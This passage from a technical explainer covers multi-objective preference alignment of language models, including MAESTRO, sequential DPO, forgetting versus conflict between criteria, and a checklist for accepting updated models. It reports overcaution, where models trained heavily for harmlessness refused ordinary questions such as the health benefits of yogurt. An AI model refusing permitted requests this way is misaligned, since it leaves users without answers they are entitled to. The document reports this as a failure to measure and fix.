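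The tests used the same rubrics and levels as the training data, and three of the four rubrics reward variations on unconventional writing (one is an expansion of another). The results show that a small model can learn a dozen settings with little compute, but not that it can produce a level between two of them or combine two rubrics, which Gallego leaves to future work. The tests also don't cover criteria that conflict as sharply as helpfulness and harmlessness, where a model has to give up some of one to get more of the other.

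### Sampling a new balance for every prompt

A developer can cover every balance by varying the preference weights throughout training. MO-ODPO, a multi-objective form of online DPO that Gupta and colleagues published in 2025, works this way. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the program draws random preference weights for each prompt and writes them into the prompt. The current policy generates two answers, and a separate reward model for each criterion scores both. The answer with the higher weighted total becomes the preferred one, and the program updates the policy with an ordinary DPO step. After training, the user sets the weights by writing them in the prompt.

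The label records which answer won but not by how much. In the painkiller example, answer A scored 3 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and answer B scored 1 and 2. A has the higher weighted total whenever the preference weight for helpfulness is above 0.5, so the pair has the same label at 0.55 as at 0.95. Training on this pair alone therefore doesn't teach the model to respond differently at those two weights. To learn gradual control, the model needs many pairs whose winner changes at different weights.

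If one answer in a pair is better on both criteria, it wins at any balance of the two. Training on that pair improves the model but doesn't teach it to respond to the preference weights. MO-ODPO can therefore only widen differences that the policy already sometimes produces. Like multi-objective RLHF, it also needs rewards on a common scale.

When Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce MO-ODPO with adapters on Llama 2 7B, the model's results stayed similar whatever balance the prompt requested. They tried several learning rates, values of β and ways of drawing the preference weights, and rescaled the rewards as the method requires. Three more passes over the data improved the results slightly but did not spread them out.

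This collapse is weak evidence against the method. Gupta and colleagues, who trained a larger PaLM 2 model for longer and updated all its parameters, reported a wide range of trade-offs. Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to their own setting, and suspect that the range depends mainly on how readily the starting model responds to such requests. A developer with a small model still has reason to test how it responds to prompts before training it.

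### Training on the balances served worst

Random sampling requires a choice of which balances to draw most often. Gupta and colleagues draw them from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate numbers that sum to one. Its concentration parameter determines whether most draws are near an even split or near the extremes, where one criterion counts for almost everything. The best value was 1.0 on one of their benchmarks and 0.7 on another.

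MAESTRO, which Lee and colleagues published in October 2026, adjusts the distribution during training. It is the conditioned model whose 9 GPU hours compared so well with the cost of separate models and soups. The user writes a request such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and a fixed description of each criterion follows it. Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw eight balances from the current distribution, have the policy answer a prompt for each, and compute the weighted scores.
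2. Shift the distribution towards the balances with low scores.
3. Draw balances for 64 more prompts from the shifted distribution, and update the policy with PPO to raise its weighted reward.

In the second step, the program uses roughly each reward's rank in the batch, so a criterion with numerically larger rewards doesn't dominate. The PPO step uses the actual rewards, so unlike MO-ODPO, it takes account of how much better one answer is than another.

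A low score for a balance doesn't necessarily mean that the model could do better on it. If two criteria conflict so badly that no answer does well on both, an even split will score poorly under any policy, and training may focus on it with little improvement. Using ranks reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Even so, MAESTRO's moving distribution matched or beat all three fixed distributions that Lee and colleagues tried, both for harmlessness and helpfulness and for humour and helpfulness. Of the fixed distributions, the one concentrated on even splits was the best for the first pair and the worst for the second.

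They also measured how well each method serves the user it serves worst. For each balance, they computed the reward weighted by that balance, then took the lowest value and the gap between it and the highest. The comparison includes two other conditioned models, Panacea, which puts the preference weights into the model's added parameters instead of the prompt, and Rewards-in-Context, which uses supervised fine-tuning to follow target reward values in the prompt. The table gives averages over five runs on BeaverTails.

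| Method | Harmless and helpful: lowest | Harmless and helpful: spread | Humorous and helpful: lowest | Humorous and helpful: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 0.76 | 1.16 | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| Bone Soups | 0.41 | 2.00 | 0.67 | 1.82 |
| Panacea | 0.32 | 1.25 | 0.20 | 1.35 |
| Rewarded soups | 0.29 | 2.03 | 0.35 | 2.00 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.02 | 2.16 | −0.05 | 2.31 |

A small spread is weak evidence on its own, because a model unaffected by the preference weights can also have one. But MAESTRO also has a higher lowest score than the other four methods, so the worst-served user is better off with it than with any of them. When the task was to summarise Reddit posts, however, MAESTRO's lowest score ranked fourth of the five, and Bone Soups' ranked first.

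Changing the balance between criteria has less effect in summarising, because quality and faithfulness barely conflict. The reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness put two answers in the same order only 26% of the time, so improving one usually harms the other. The reward models for summary quality and faithfulness agreed 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected if they were unrelated. When Lee and colleagues used a different reward model for quality, MAESTRO gave nearly identical summaries at every setting, and even separately trained models differed only slightly.

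Control can also fail when scores are high, because "harmless" in the prompt means whatever the reward model rewards. On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a high preference weight on harmlessness led the models to refuse ordinary questions, such as what the health benefits of yogurt are. The training reward model scored those refusals highly, but a different harmlessness model, not used in training, penalised them. MAESTRO still ranked first under the new reward models, while Rewards-in-Context did far worse than before.

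### How far the control reaches beyond training

All these controls cover the criteria and levels that their developers chose for training. Lee and colleagues also tested MAESTRO models on a criterion they had not been trained on. They prompted a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness to balance humour and helpfulness, and then did the reverse with a model trained on humour and helpfulness. These models covered a range of trade-offs four to five times as wide as the starting model did with the same prompts, so they had evidently learned something general about following percentages. However, the starting model hardly responded to the percentages, and only one criterion was new in each test because both pairs included helpfulness.

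Free text could cover many more preferences, because a user can describe one that nobody listed in advance. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, trained a Mistral 7B model called Janus to follow such descriptions. They collected 66,000 instructions and had GPT-4 Turbo write three system messages for each, along with an answer to suit each message. One message might describe a programmer who wants only code, and another a beginner who wants several approaches with explanations. Every message combines preferences about style, the reader's background knowledge, how informative the answer should be, and harmlessness.

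The main version of Janus used only supervised fine-tuning on these answers. For another version, the team fine-tuned on a third of the data and then ran DPO, using the answer written for the stated message as the preferred answer and one written for a different message as the rejected answer.

They tested the models on 921 system messages that were not in the training data. Human judges rated Janus's answer at least as good as Mistral 7B Instruct's 75.2% of the time. The figure was 72.4% against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 66.4% against a 2023 version of GPT-4. When GPT-4 Turbo rated the answers from 1 to 5, Janus scored 4.17, its DPO version 4.24 and Mistral 7B Instruct 3.93. The human ratings are better evidence because GPT-4 Turbo had also written the answers Janus learned from.

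Other results suggest that a good part of this improvement is a gain in general quality. A model trained on ordinary helpful answers scored 3.88, and one trained on the same varied answers as Janus but without the system messages scored 4.01. Adding the messages to the training data raised the score to 4.17. So a little under half of the total gain came from the varied answers, and the rest from stating the preferences. When the Janus team removed the system messages at test time, Janus's score fell only slightly. They present this as a sign of robustness, but it also means that a model can do well on the benchmark without any statement of what the user wants.

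A more direct test is whether the answers change when the message does. For each instruction, the team measured how much the wording of the three answers overlapped, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average was 0.23 for Janus, 0.26 for Mistral 7B Instruct and 0.28 for GPT-4 Turbo. Janus's answers varied more, but the difference is small, and a change in wording may not be the change the user requested. Nobody tested whether the answers follow when one preference is varied by degrees. A free-text request can name almost any preference but, like any other prompt, has no scale for setting how strongly it should apply.

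The test messages were also new but similar to the training messages. A language model helped to write both sets, and both describe the same sort of user. The charity that writes for nine-year-olds would probably benefit, because Janus was trained on many messages about what a reader already knows. The charity would have more trouble with a quality that its staff recognise but can't put into words, such as the tone their young readers trust. Staff could pick the better of two answers but couldn't write the system message, and the model would need further training to learn from their choices.

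## Adding a new criterion after training

Suppose the charity has an assistant trained with DPO for helpfulness and harmlessness. Prompting hasn't produced the right tone, so staff have gone through several thousand pairs of answers and marked which one in each pair better suits a nine-year-old. The charity wants a model that meets the new criterion without becoming less helpful or more harmful. The table compares five ways to get one.

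| Route | Collect | Train | Store | Recheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on all data | New pairs, plus all the old ones | One full DPO run from the original reference model | One model and the old pairs | Everything |
| Sequential DPO | New pairs | One DPO run from the current model | One model, plus the old one as a backup | Old criteria, especially where they conflict with the new one |
| Separate model, mixed in at generation | New pairs | One DPO run from the original reference model | Both models, and sometimes the reference model | Every setting on offer |
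| Sequential DPO with the old implicit reward as a margin | New pairs | As for sequential DPO, after scoring the new pairs with the old model and its reference model | As for sequential DPO | Old criteria, especially on prompts unlike the new pairs |
| Small add-on per user | New pairs for each user, plus many of the model's own answers | One long preparatory run, then a small network per user | One adapted model and a small network per user | The adapted model once, then each add-on |

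### Buying labels and retraining on everything

Every way of adding a criterion requires labels for it. If raters judge every pair on every criterion, the number of labels grows in proportion to the number of criteria. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that chooses which pairs to label on which criteria. It requests a label when the policy's current preference is probably wrong on that criterion and the resulting update would differ from those that earlier labels produced.

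With Qwen3.5-9B and 1,800 labels, this raised the average reward from 9.37 under random selection to 10.72 on a dataset with two criteria. On a dataset with five criteria, the average rose only from 69.46 to 69.55, so random selection is a reasonable default there. Vu and colleagues also found that discarding every pair on which the criteria disagree can make the model worse. For the charity, a pair in which the simpler answer is also less complete is useful because it shows how much completeness staff would give up for a simpler answer.

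Retraining on all the data protects the old criteria most directly, because their pairs are still in the loss. This seldom takes too much compute to be practical. A more common obstacle is that the team doesn't have the old pairs, for instance because it started from someone else's model.

Criteria can also conflict during joint training. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* that a step that reduces the weighted sum of the criteria's DPO losses can still worsen one criterion. Suppose two criteria have gradients of length 1 with a cosine of −0.8 between them, so they point in largely opposite directions. With preference weights of 0.8 and 0.2, a small step along the combined gradient improves the first criterion at a rate of 0.64 and worsens the second at a rate of 0.44.

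Chen and colleagues' method, RACO, searches near the combined gradient for a step that is better for whichever criterion is doing worst. It limits each criterion's share of the correction to its preference weight, so the correction doesn't override the chosen balance. They report better trade-offs than other methods that don't use reward models, using Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3. However, they prove that training can converge only where the gradient of the ordinary weighted loss is zero. RACO therefore mainly changes the path training takes, and it still averages labels instead of rewards.

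The operator can add a separate model for reading level without changing the existing assistant. Mixing the two models' logits lets the operator give the new criterion less weight for adult readers, but it requires running at least two models for every token.

### What sequential DPO does at the exact optimum

Sequential DPO trains the current model on the new preference pairs, using a frozen copy of that model as the reference model. It does not need the old pairs for training or a second model at generation.

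Call the original reference model π_ref and the first reward r₁. At the optimum, the first stage gives

π₁(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r₁(x, y)/β₁)

The second stage has its own reward r₂ and its own β₂, and π₁ is now the reference model:

π₂(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x) · exp(r₂(x, y)/β₂)

Substituting the first line into the second gives

π₂(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( r₁(x, y)/β₁ + r₂(x, y)/β₂ )

If both stages use the same β, the result is the ideal policy for the sum of the two rewards, and the order of the stages does not matter. The same substitution works for any number of stages. *φ-DPO* (Truong, Tran and colleagues, 2026) applies the second formula to models that handle both images and text, using the previous stage's model as the reference each time.

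In the three-answer example, the first stage produced the detail model. We now add a reward for brevity, which is 1 for A and 0 for the other answers.

| Policy | A (brief) | B (detailed) | C (off topic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Detail model, β = 0.5 | 0.171 | 0.760 | 0.069 |
| Detail, then brevity with β = 0.5 | 0.605 | 0.363 | 0.033 |
| Detail, then brevity with β = 1 | 0.360 | 0.587 | 0.053 |
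| Both in one run on pooled labels, β = 0.5 | 0.569 | 0.342 | 0.089 |

After the second stage with β = 0.5, the odds of A against B are back to 5 to 3, their value before any preference training, so the preference for B over A is gone.

Sequential training also moves the model further than one joint run at the same β, because it adds the rewards whereas the joint run roughly averages them. C falls to 3.3% with sequential training and 8.9% with the joint run. Each further stage at the same β will therefore usually move the model further still, unless the new rewards cancel the old ones. The second stage's β also determines how much weight the new criterion has relative to the old one. Doubling it halves the influence of brevity, which leaves B ahead.

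### Conflict and forgetting

In this example, the final policy retains what it learned in the first stage. The detail reward favours B over A by 1 and the brevity reward favours A over B by 1, so they cancel. B and C have the same brevity reward, so only the detail reward separates them. The final policy's implicit reward for B exceeds that for C by 0.5 × log[(0.363/0.300) / (0.033/0.200)], which is 1, the same as after the first stage.

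A model's score on an old criterion can therefore fall for two reasons. The first is *conflict*, in which training on the new criterion lowers the score on the old one, and would do so even in a model that had never learned the old one. The second is *forgetting*, which is any further loss. Resolving a conflict requires deciding how much each criterion should count, while forgetting is a fault in training that better methods might avoid.

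Forgetting is possible because the second-stage loss contains only the new pairs. The model uses the same parameters for old and new prompts, so training on these pairs also affects its answers to the old prompts, and no term in the loss measures that effect. The DPO loss is 0.693 when the model is identical to its predecessor and can fall only if the two diverge, so Truong and colleagues can't be right to interpret a small loss as a sign that the model has stayed close to its predecessor.

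### Eight sequential runs

In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two criteria in succession, in both orders, for each of four datasets. They trained adapters about 1% as large as the model, with β = 0.3 and one pass over at most 9,000 pairs per stage. After each stage, they measured the margin for both criteria on held-out pairs, relative to the original model. A margin of 0 therefore means that the preference is no stronger than before either stage.

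The effect on the first criterion ranged from a large loss to a large gain. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, harmlessness training reduced the helpfulness margin from 0.731 to 0.228. Accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive margin, fell from 66.1% to 55.4%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, many of the harmlessness pairs contrast a refusal with a clearly unsafe answer, and the harmlessness margin was already 14.071 after the first stage. Helpfulness training then raised it to 16.930. On UltraFeedback, training for instruction following also improved honesty, and training for honesty improved instruction following.

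Bhandari and colleagues describe the HH-RLHF result as partial forgetting, but their measurements fit a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness better. Training the original model on harmlessness alone lowered its helpfulness margin by 0.508. Subtracting this from the 0.731 from helpfulness training gives a predicted margin of 0.223, almost exactly the model's margin after both stages. The table shows the same calculation for all eight criteria.

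| Dataset and criterion | After training on it alone | After training on the other one alone | Sum | After both, this one first | After both, this one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 0.731 | −0.508 | 0.223 | 0.228 | 0.283 |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 0.925 | −0.362 | 0.563 | 0.707 | 0.609 |
| HelpSteer2, verbosity | 4.048 | −0.363 | 3.685 | 3.776 | 3.780 |
| HelpSteer2, coherence | 0.925 | −0.005 | 0.920 | 0.720 | 1.023 |
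| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness | 0.622 | 0.761 | 1.383 | 1.230 | 1.575 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness | 14.071 | 1.318 | 15.389 | 16.930 | 13.184 |
| UltraFeedback, instruction following | 8.195 | 6.152 | 14.347 | 15.114 | 15.745 |
| UltraFeedback, honesty | 5.331 | 7.471 | 12.802 | 13.114 | 13.572 |

The sum is a good estimate, with all 16 results within 27% of it. Six of the eight criteria did worse when trained first than when trained second, but mostly by a little. If forgetting were the main effect, all eight would have done much worse when trained first. Coherence is the clearest candidate for forgetting, because it fell from 0.925 to 0.720 when verbosity was trained second, even though training on verbosity alone hardly affected coherence.

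The close match doesn't prove that training reached the ideal policy. Small changes to a network's parameters have roughly additive effects on its outputs, so two short training stages would produce a similar pattern anyway.

Two criteria can conflict even when raters did not disagree about the same answers. In the HH-RLHF data, helpfulness and harmlessness share fewer than 1% of their prompts, and no pair of answers has opposite labels for the two criteria. Harmlessness training probably made the model more cautious with ordinary requests as well as dangerous ones. A team could try to prevent this by adding pairs in which a direct answer to an innocent question is preferred to a needlessly cautious one.

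An average margin can also hide declines on individual pairs. When harmlessness training came second on PKU-SafeRLHF, the average helpfulness margin rose from 0.622 to 1.230 while accuracy fell from 67.3% to 57.4%, so a few pairs must have gained a lot while many others lost a little. In the HH-RLHF run where helpfulness came first, only 39.3% of helpfulness pairs improved in the second stage on a length-corrected measure. The declines were largest in the quarter of pairs on which the model had been most confident.

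To look for a cause, Bhandari and colleagues compared the gradients of the old and new losses during the second stage. A cosine of −1 between them would mean that each step directly undid the earlier training. The averages for the eight runs lay between −0.007 and 0.028, so the gradients were almost at right angles. They conclude that direct opposition is probably not the main cause and suggest indirect drift instead. However, noise in small-batch gradients pushes the measured cosine towards 0, so a weak but steady opposition could go unnoticed.

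The team tested one model and trained only adapters, so updating all the parameters might give different results. They also scored fixed answers instead of having the model write new ones. Because of likelihood displacement, the margins between those scores don't show what users would have noticed.

### Using the old model's implicit reward as a margin

A team without the old pairs still has the old model, whose implicit reward can score the new pairs on the old criterion. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Preference Optimization*, subtract this score difference in the second-stage loss, much as MODPO does with a separate reward model. With the same β in both stages, the loss for a pair is

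−log σ( β · [ log( π₂(y_w|x) / π₁(y_w|x) ) − log( π₂(y_l|x) / π₁(y_l|x) ) ] − α · [ r̂₁(x, y_w) − r̂₁(x, y_l) ] )

Here r̂₁ is the old model's implicit reward, β log(π₁/π_ref), and α sets how much extra importance the old criterion gets. With α = 0, this is ordinary sequential DPO.

Suppose α = 1 and the old model's implicit reward differs by 1 between the two answers in a new pair. The pair then starts with a gradient weight of 0.73 if the new label agrees with the old model's ranking and 0.27 if it disagrees, instead of the usual 0.5. The policy therefore learns more from pairs on which it can improve both criteria.

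At the exact optimum, the policy is proportional to π_ref · exp( ((1 + α)r₁ + r₂)/β ), so the margin gives the old reward more weight. In the three-answer example, α = 0.5 gives probabilities of 0.372, 0.607 and 0.020. The odds of B against A are the same as with β = 1 in the second stage and no margin. However, the margin moves the model further from the reference model, because it strengthens the old criterion instead of weakening the new one as a higher β does.

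Lou and colleagues tested the method with Llama 2 on about 27,000 pairs that raters had ranked separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. On two tests of helpfulness, the models beat plain sequential DPO in 78% to 82% of comparisons. On two tests of harmlessness, the 13-billion-parameter model won 54% and 58% of comparisons, but the 7-billion-parameter model won only 41% and 42%, so it became more helpful but less harmless than with plain sequential DPO.

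The method also beat a single DPO run on mixed labels in every test. That baseline was weak, though, because it put harmlessness first and labelled pairs at random when both answers were harmless. A fairer comparison would have kept the helpfulness labels for those pairs.

The training needs only stored log-probabilities from the earlier models, so it adds little computation. But the margin applies only to the new pairs. If all the charity's pairs are answers to children's homework questions, nothing in the loss keeps the assistant careful with medical questions. The implicit reward is also less reliable on unfamiliar wording, which adds to the risk.

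### A small add-on for each user

Retraining a model for every user would take a lot of compute even with adapters, because each training step still runs the whole language model. *Disentangling Preference Representation and Text Generation for Efficient Individual Preference Alignment* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by representing each user's preference in a much smaller network.

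One method first trains an encoder that compresses an answer into 32 numbers, and an adapter that feeds those numbers to the language model as extra context. Both learn from the model's own answers, without preference labels, until the numbers carry enough information to steer the model towards a particular kind of answer. For each new preference, the method then trains a small encoder, starting from the first encoder's parameters, to choose suitable numbers for a prompt. This step uses a form of DPO that compares sets of 32 numbers instead of texts. A set counts as better if it fits the preferred answer more closely than the rejected one. This step is quick because the language model doesn't run during it.

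| Model and task | DPO with adapters, hours per preference | Add-on, hours per preference | One-off preparation, hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, film reviews | 0.47 | 0.08 | about 3 |
| GPT-2, dialogue | 0.48 | 0.11 | about 3 |
| GPT-J-6B, summaries | 2.62 | 0.29 | about 42 |
| Llama 3 8B, dialogue | 4.27 | 0.63 | 26.22 |

Zhang and colleagues report that the add-on cuts training time by 80% to 90% for each new preference, and these figures give savings of 77% to 89%. With Llama 3 8B, the add-on saves 3.64 hours per preference, so it takes about eight preferences to make up for the 26 hours of preparation. With GPT-J, it takes about 18. The charity has only one new criterion, so an ordinary adapter would take far less time.

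The add-on's output was at least as good as the adapters' in most tests. On the film reviews, the average share of answers preferred to the originals rose from about 52% to 83.3% with the add-on and to 80.8% with DPO adapters. When people judged 688 summaries, they preferred those from the add-on to the originals 63.3% of the time, compared with 54.8% for DPO.

However, no individual users took part in these tests. Each "user" was a type of preference, such as a liking for positive reviews or for answers that ask questions, and an automatic classifier or GPT-3.5 supplied most of the labels. The training sets contained between 50,000 and 93,000 pairs. No real person would label that many, and the method reduces the training time but not the number of labels.

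An add-on is easy to remove, and one user's training can't affect another's. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an add-on may have difficulty making fundamental changes to what the model writes. If the assistant almost never produces something a nine-year-old can follow, 32 numbers may not be enough to make it do so.

### Protections against forgetting

Using a larger β, a smaller learning rate or fewer pairs in the second stage limits how much the model forgets, but also how much it learns. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) found this trade-off when they trained seven models, with up to 80 billion parameters, further on legal and medical data. Regularisation reduced forgetting, but the models also gained less from the training.

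Another option is *replay*, which mixes some of the old pairs into the new training data. This puts the old preferences back into the second-stage loss, so it is worth trying for a team that still has those pairs. However, there is little direct evidence on replay in sequential DPO. Bhandari and colleagues tested no protections, and Thede and colleagues found that changing the data mixture had mixed effects that depended on the capability measured.

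The source of the answers may matter more. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, then retested it on unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning hardly changed the model's earlier abilities, while supervised fine-tuning reduced them much more for the same gains on the new task.

The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the old and new models on the new task's prompts, averaged over the old model's answers. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. Reinforcement learning changed the model less because it trained on answers the model had just generated, which were already fairly likely.

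This study didn't test DPO. The closest method it tested was SimPO, which also learns from preferred and rejected answers. SimPO forgot about as much as supervised fine-tuning did, so rejected answers are evidently not enough to prevent forgetting. But SimPO's training pairs came from outside sources, and it lacks the reference model that limits DPO. The study also measured general abilities rather than preferences learned in an earlier stage, so it doesn't show how much sequential DPO forgets.

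Thede and colleagues tested DPO and found that it caused less drift than supervised fine-tuning and could partly restore abilities that the fine-tuning had damaged. This doesn't contradict the SimPO result, because Shenfeld and colleagues compared methods at equal performance on the new task, whereas Thede and colleagues used fixed training settings. DPO may have caused less drift partly because it changed the models less.

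A DPO team can still apply the main lesson by having the current model write the answers for the new pairs. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) suggests that these answers needn't be regenerated for every update. In supervised fine-tuning, using answers from the starting model alone didn't prevent forgetting, but sampling new ones at the start of each pass over the data reduced it substantially. Semi-online DPO also refreshes its answers periodically, but none of these studies tested whether this protects an earlier preference.

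The KL divergence on new prompts is also worth measuring because it requires no old data. The team samples answers from the old model, takes the log of the ratio of each answer's old probability to its new one, and averages the results. A high value may indicate forgetting but does not prove it. In the three-answer example, the divergence is 0.40 although nothing was forgotten.

Merging the old and new models by averaging their parameters does not reliably prevent forgetting. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports that merging failed to reduce forgetting even in a simple case with two models.

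### Accepting the updated model

A falling loss and a higher score on the new criterion aren't enough to justify replacing the old model. Thede and colleagues describe an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model that looked stable after training on legal data. Its knowledge and instruction-following scores had risen by less than 1%, but its multilingual performance had fallen by 16.4%. The following checklist applies to any of the five routes.

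1. Before training, choose fixed sets of prompts and pairs for every old criterion, record the old model's results, and decide how large a loss is acceptable. Thede and colleagues treat a relative fall of under 1% as no change, 1% to 5% as minor, 5% to 10% as moderate, 10% to 20% as major and anything larger as catastrophic.
2. Have the new model write answers to unfamiliar prompts, and ask the people who wanted the new criterion to judge them. Compare these with the old model's answers when the prompt asks for the same quality. If prompting does as well, the training wasn't needed.
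3. Measure both the average margin and the accuracy on the old criteria. Use the original reference model for every stage, so that the numbers are comparable.
4. If an old criterion has lost ground, train a copy of the original reference model on the new pairs alone and measure its margin on the old criterion. Add this to the old model's margin. If the sum roughly matches the updated model's margin, the problem is mainly conflict, and the team has to choose a balance. If the updated model is clearly worse, suspect forgetting and try replay or fresh answers.
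5. Test safety on written answers. Include dangerous requests that the model should refuse and innocent ones that it shouldn't.
6. Retest general abilities, including knowledge, reasoning, factual accuracy and other languages, and reword some questions to see whether the answers hold up.
7. Compare default habits, such as answer length, hedging, formatting and how readily the model answers.
8. Check that the model still follows precise instructions, produces the required output formats, uses tools and citations correctly, and keeps track of long documents and conversations.
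9. Read the answers that changed most, including some where the average score improved.
10. Keep the old model, the original reference model and all the labelled pairs, with a record of which criterion each label was for. The team will need them to undo the change or to add the next criterion.
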